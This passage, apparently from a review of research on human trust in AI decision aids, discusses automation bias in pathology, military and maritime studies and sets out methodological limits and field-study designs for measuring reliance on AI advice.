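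Later evidence from pathology suggests a smaller problem. Rosbach and colleagues asked pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but about 7 per cent of the time they abandoned a correct estimate because of wrong advice. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. Experts with more experience relied on the AI less.

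*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives a reason to expect less automation bias at work than in most experiments. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias and four did not. All four of those used experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the others paid online workers to judge things they knew little about. But the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment showed automation bias on a familiar task, so expertise in the right field doesn't guarantee protection. How wrong the advice looks, how often it has been right before, and what happens to someone who misses an error may matter as much as expertise.

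Answers to a trust questionnaire can be a poor guide to how often people follow wrong advice from AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 young people with some university education, who had done the same task in an earlier survey. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice and could change their answer. The two groups reported almost equal trust in AI, at 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the earlier group on a scale from 0 to 1. But the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the trials analysed, compared with 9.0 per cent for the earlier group.

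Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference between the cadets and the public. But the cadets were also better at the task, answering 77 per cent correctly in practice rounds compared with 52 per cent for the public, and people who can see the right answer have less reason to abandon it. The cadets took the survey in 2025 and the public in 2022, when fewer people had used AI tools. The cadets were not yet officers and had no experience of relying on such advice in combat.

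### Bridge officers on Norwegian ships

An operator's answer also depends on which system they have in mind. The doctoral thesis *Safety Implications of Maritime Bridge Officers' Trust in Automated and Autonomous Technology* (2026) combines observations and interviews on highly automated car ferries in Norway with a survey of 2,016 bridge officers on Norwegian ships. Officers generally trusted the automation they already had and saw it as an extension of their tools. They came to trust a system when it behaved in line with what they considered good seamanship. However, officers who were highly committed to their profession tended to doubt the safety of future autonomous ships.

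The two methods make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Observers on the ferries could see crews adapting both the technology and their own routines, which a questionnaire would probably miss. The survey reached far more officers than anyone could interview and let the researcher test whether professional commitment was associated with mistrust. About half of the respondents also wrote comments, so the researcher could look for worries the questionnaire didn't list. Officers mentioned losing their skills, unreliable technology, and who would handle an emergency.

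The thesis suggests that mistrust of autonomous ships may partly come from an unspoken worry that seamanship and officers' independence will be valued less. If so, officers who report low trust may be defending their profession as well as judging the technology, and better safety figures might not change their answer. They may still be right about the risks, since people who know a job well may also know best what automation would miss.

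The survey measured perceptions of systems that did not yet fully exist, so it can't show what mistrustful officers would do on a real autonomous ship. They might take control too early, or watch the system more closely and catch more of its errors. Researchers could compare officers' answers with records of when those officers took over from the automation on existing ferries. Experienced captains who had not seen the answers could then judge whether each takeover was necessary.

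### What interviews leave uncertain

Interview studies of trust usually have about eight to 30 participants, which is enough to find common problems but not to rule out others. If a problem affects one operator in four, a random sample of eight has a 90 per cent chance of including at least one operator who has it. But if none of the eight has a particular problem, it could plausibly affect up to about 31 per cent of operators.

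Interviewees are seldom a random sample. People who volunteer to discuss a tool may like it more than their colleagues do, or have a complaint to make. Interviewing more volunteers would not correct this bias. Researchers could use usage records to invite heavy users, occasional users and non-users, then report how many in each group refused.

Hindsight is a particular problem for the critical incident technique, because participants usually know how the event ended. An analyst who doubted a report that turned out to be wrong may remember a clear reason for the doubt, but might have forgotten the doubt if the report had been right. The analyst's account then makes trust look better calibrated than it was.

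Finally, researchers may find the factors they expected to find. An interviewer who asks whether operators understood a tool will hear a lot about understanding. Coders who must assign each remark to a factor on an existing list, as they did for MACHINA, can't easily discover that the list is wrong. A second team could code the same interviews without the list and report how many remarks fitted none of the listed factors.

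Experiments can also remove factors from such lists. Küper and colleagues tested five personal characteristics that earlier research had linked to trusting or accepting technology. A general tendency to trust technology was associated with more trust and reliance, and medical experience was associated with less of both. Interest in technology, a feeling of control over it, and enjoyment of difficult thinking predicted neither. These three might still matter for another tool, but without the test they would have seemed as well supported as the other two.

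### Field designs that would do better

A hospital could calculate both ratios from real work. For a random sample of patients, clinicians would enter a quick judgement before seeing the software's advice. The software would then record its advice, the final decision and what happened to the patient. Sampling would limit the extra work and make it harder for clinicians to anticipate when they would be asked. Specialists who had not seen the advice would have to decide the right answer, because treatment can prevent the outcome that the software predicted.

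Such a study would need many cases. If a tool is wrong 5 per cent of the time and clinicians would have been right on their own in 80 per cent of those cases, 1,000 decisions give researchers only 40 chances to see whether clinicians resist the wrong advice. Experiments avoid this problem by making errors common, but frequent errors may make people more watchful than they would be at work. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

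To test a trust factor, researchers would have to vary it. They could add reasons to the alerts on randomly chosen wards, leave the alerts on other wards unchanged, and measure trust, both ratios and patients' outcomes on every ward. If the reasons raised trust but not relative self-reliance, the hospital would know to look for another way to help staff catch errors. The trials of CONCERN and the Colorado child-welfare tool had already randomised who could see a score, so adding a short trust questionnaire would have taken little work.

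Records of reliance should also include more than a yes or no. Choudhury and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sivaraman and colleagues in which intensive care clinicians often accepted part of an AI treatment recommendation and rejected or delayed the rest. A doctor who gives half the recommended fluid and checks again in an hour may be using the advice better than one who accepts it in full.

It would be unethical to give staff deliberately wrong advice about real patients, so researchers need realistic simulations to study how they respond to it. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* tested 38 intensive care doctors with AI advice in a physical simulation instead of on paper. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* gave doctors suggestions while they were still gathering information in a simulated consultation.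 Doctors may still take more risks than usual because simulated patients can't be harmed, but they have to divide their attention much as they do at work.

Interviews would be more informative alongside these records. A researcher could choose several decisions at random from a nurse's shift, including uneventful ones, and ask about them the same day, before anyone knew the patients' outcomes. If the nurse remembered checking a patient before dismissing an alert, but the record showed that the dismissal took two seconds, the researcher could ask what had happened in between.
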